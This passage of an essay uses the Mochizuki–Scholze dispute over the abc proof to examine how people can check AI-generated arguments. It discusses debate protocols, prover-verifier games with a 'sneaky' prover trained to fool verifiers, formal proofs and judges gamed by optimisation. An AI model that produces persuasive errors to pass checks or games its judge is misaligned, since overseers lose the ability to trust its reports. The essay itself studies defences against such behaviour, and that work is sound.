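An argument is "stable" if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning can easily be unstable. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. If the errors are independent, all 100 claims are true only 37 per cent of the time, and if no two errors ever occur together, the figure could be as low as zero. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish the correct ones from the false ones.

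Applied to IUT, again by inference, the protocol would let Scholze and Stix estimate the chance that the step to Corollary 3.12 holds, at say 10 per cent, without having to show that Mochizuki's theory contradicts itself or that their simplified version is faithful to it. Mochizuki would then have to divide the step into parts to argue that 10 per cent is too low. If he could not make that case, the judge would decline to accept the proof, without declaring it false.

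That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it has a serious drawback in mathematics, where many correct proofs are long and fragile. The guarantees are also theorems about idealised players and don't show that training would produce an estimator as good as the one in the proof.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which is about catching errors. It defined stability by conditional probabilities, while the corrected definition uses the overall probability of each claim. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and it helped that the definition was explicit enough for everyone to see what was wrong.

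### Training a prover to be checkable

Another approach is to train the prover to write solutions that weaker readers can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions became accurate but harder to read. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

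They then trained the model to play two roles against a much smaller verifier. They rewarded the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned from both. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions also became subtler, and in a pilot study with some design flaws, people found them harder to spot.

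Training a model to write readable solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as 60 per cent accuracy for such a model and 80 for one trained only to be correct. To avoid the loss, they use one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their tests the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translated solutions 56.9, while a single model trained in roughly the earlier way scored 22.3. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

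Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver. People who write surveys of IUT are in effect translators, and by this standard any correct proof of abc would be a faithful translation of Mochizuki's papers, even one that used none of his ideas. The measure is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but it can't show whether the original reasoning was sound.

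The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal, the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Referees who learned a theory from its author have a related problem, even though nobody is trying to fool them.

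The training needs problems with known answers, and these experiments used school problems. Nobody has a list of correct answers for problems at the level of abc, so one would have to hope that the habit of writing clearly carries over from easy problems to hard ones.

### Four remedies and their costs

The surest remedy is to demand a formal proof. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that forcing AI systems to write in a formal language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but wrong proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares AI provers with Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose 1913 letter G. H. Hardy had to decipher carefully. With a formal proof, a reader needs to understand only the terms in the theorem.

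Formalizing a proof can take a human author a prohibitive amount of work, and the parts in doubt take the most. In *Mochizuki on computer verification of abc* (2022), a message to a mailing list, Timothy Chow discusses whether someone who doesn't understand a proof could formalize it. He accepts that members of a large team needn't understand the whole proof. But somebody has to understand each part, and in IUT the missing part is the one that outsiders don't understand. Accepting only formal proofs would also have meant rejecting many correct arguments in the past. Formalization takes much less work for an AI that can write Lean, as the Riemann proof shows, so it is reasonable to routinely require formal proofs from such a system.

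*Some Notes on AI*, a post on Woit's blog, describes AI agents as better at saying convincing things than true ones and recommends formal checking as the answer. It also expresses hope that the same tools will conclusively show a gap in Mochizuki's proof. That is probably too much to expect, because a failed formalization can't prove that no argument exists.

The second remedy is for someone else to derive the result independently. Joshi attempted this and arrived at a third position that neither side accepts, so mathematicians now have two disputed proofs to assess. A new derivation resolves the deadlock only if people can check it more easily than the original.

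It is easy to ask several AI systems for an answer, but their agreement may be weak evidence. If two systems are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, both are wrong close to 10 per cent of the time. Even when the errors are independent, agreement supports only the conclusion and doesn't show that either system's argument for it is sound.

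A judge could instead insist on an explanation they can restate. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) propose making something like this a basic rule of mathematics. Every proof, however long, would need at least one simplified version of limited size that a verifier accepts, with a measure of how far it departs from the original. LANA's compressed account of IUT would be a candidate for such a version. But Mochizuki and Scholze's dispute is about which simplifications are harmless, and the rule requires a measure of the difference without providing one.

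Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) calls for mathematicians to give more credit to what he calls motivated explanations, in which each new idea appears only after the problem it solves. The participants at Oxford in 2015 were asking for something like this. Sanderson admits that such an explanation is not simply valid or invalid, and writes that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations."

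A judge may feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. An explanation can be persuasive without being true, and selecting for persuasiveness makes this problem worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with real quality. When this judge picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates, the improvement was only half of what a perfect judge would have achieved. If a system trains against a fixed judge for long enough, real quality can start to fall while the judge's scores keep rising.

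One safeguard would be to test the judge with several versions of the argument, some with a step deliberately broken, and see whether the judge can tell which ones still work. A judge who approves them all has learned to repeat the explanation but can't use it to find errors. A supporter and a critic of IUT could both take such a test on the last step of Corollary 3.12, if they could first agree on what the intact version is.

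Track records can't settle this dispute, although trusting the prover's record is the easiest remedy. Mochizuki had proved important theorems before 2012, which is why anyone read the IUT papers at all, but Scholze's record is at least as good.

An AI system can have a much longer record than any person. If it makes no errors in 300 independent checks, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent on tasks like those in the sample. But people most need to trust the system on tasks they can't check, and the sample can't include those.

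### Outside mathematics

Most questions that people will put to advanced AI have no formal statement, and each remedy loses something there.

| Remedy | What remains of it outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | It covers parts that one can state exactly, such as whether a program meets a written specification. |
| Independent re-derivation | A second team repeats the experiment or makes its own estimate without seeing the first. |
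| Explanation the judge can restate | It remains available, but no calculation settles a dispute about whether it is right. |
| Track record | It works where outcomes arrive soon and often, and poorly for rare or distant events. |

Suppose an AI system advises that a chemical plant can safely run at a higher pressure. Lean could check the algebra, but not whether the equations describe the steel in the tank. The engineers could ask a second system, preferably one with different training, to review the advice. They could also ask which measurement would show that the advice is wrong, and take that measurement on a spare tank.

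The engineers can test the advice in practice, which makes them better off than readers of IUT, since no feasible experiment or computer search could refute Corollary 3.12. They are worse off when the advice concerns something they can't try out in advance, such as how a large institution will behave in ten years. Then they have only explanations, second opinions and the adviser's record on easier questions.

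Debate with probabilities may suit such questions better than it suits mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that where human judgments are imprecise, one should distrust any conclusion that depends on many of them being very exact. An engineer would normally want several separate reasons to think the plant safe, so that one could turn out wrong without disaster, but a number theorist can't ask for that redundancy in a proof.

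### Where the analogy stops

IUT is a single case, and people know about it because the dispute is unresolved. Mathematicians find and fix errors in other papers all the time, including one that Dimitrov and Venkatesh pointed out in a paper of Mochizuki's in 2012. The dispute shows that very good checkers can reach a deadlock, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will.

Mochizuki is also sincere, as far as anyone can tell. He has spent years replying to objections and has nothing to gain from a proof he knows to be wrong. An AI system rewarded for convincing people might produce persuasive errors far more systematically. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest system can follow all the rules of a debate and still disclose, through the transcript, information it should have kept private.

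In his October 2025 report, Mochizuki likens his critics' writing to the "hallucinations" of language models, because he thinks they lack the training to stand behind what they write. He is referring to Boyd's article and a series of preprints, evidently Joshi's. A sceptic could make the same comparison with the IUT papers, so an outsider who sees only fluent technical prose on both sides can't use it to decide between them.

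Loyalty and reputation also affect this dispute. Mochizuki's closest supporters are colleagues who have worked for years on his theory, and his best-known critics have publicly committed themselves to their judgment. Copies of an AI system have no careers to protect, although systems from one company may share a bias that has much the same effect as loyalty.

The largest difference is that people can demand more of an AI system than of a person. They can question it at any hour, have a hundred copies explain the same step separately, and tell it to write the step in Lean. Mochizuki declined to lecture abroad, and by his account Scholze and Stix declined to continue the discussion.

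So an AI's failure to explain a step would be stronger evidence against a proof than Mochizuki's. In the example above, a correct proof had a 10 per cent chance of going unexplained, partly because people get tired, busy or offended. If an AI system without these excuses had only a 2 per cent chance of failing to explain a correct proof, the same failure would reduce the judge's confidence from 70 to about 7 per cent. The one remaining innocent explanation would be that the argument is correct but has no version short enough for a person to follow. Within mathematics, a formal proof would deal with that possibility.
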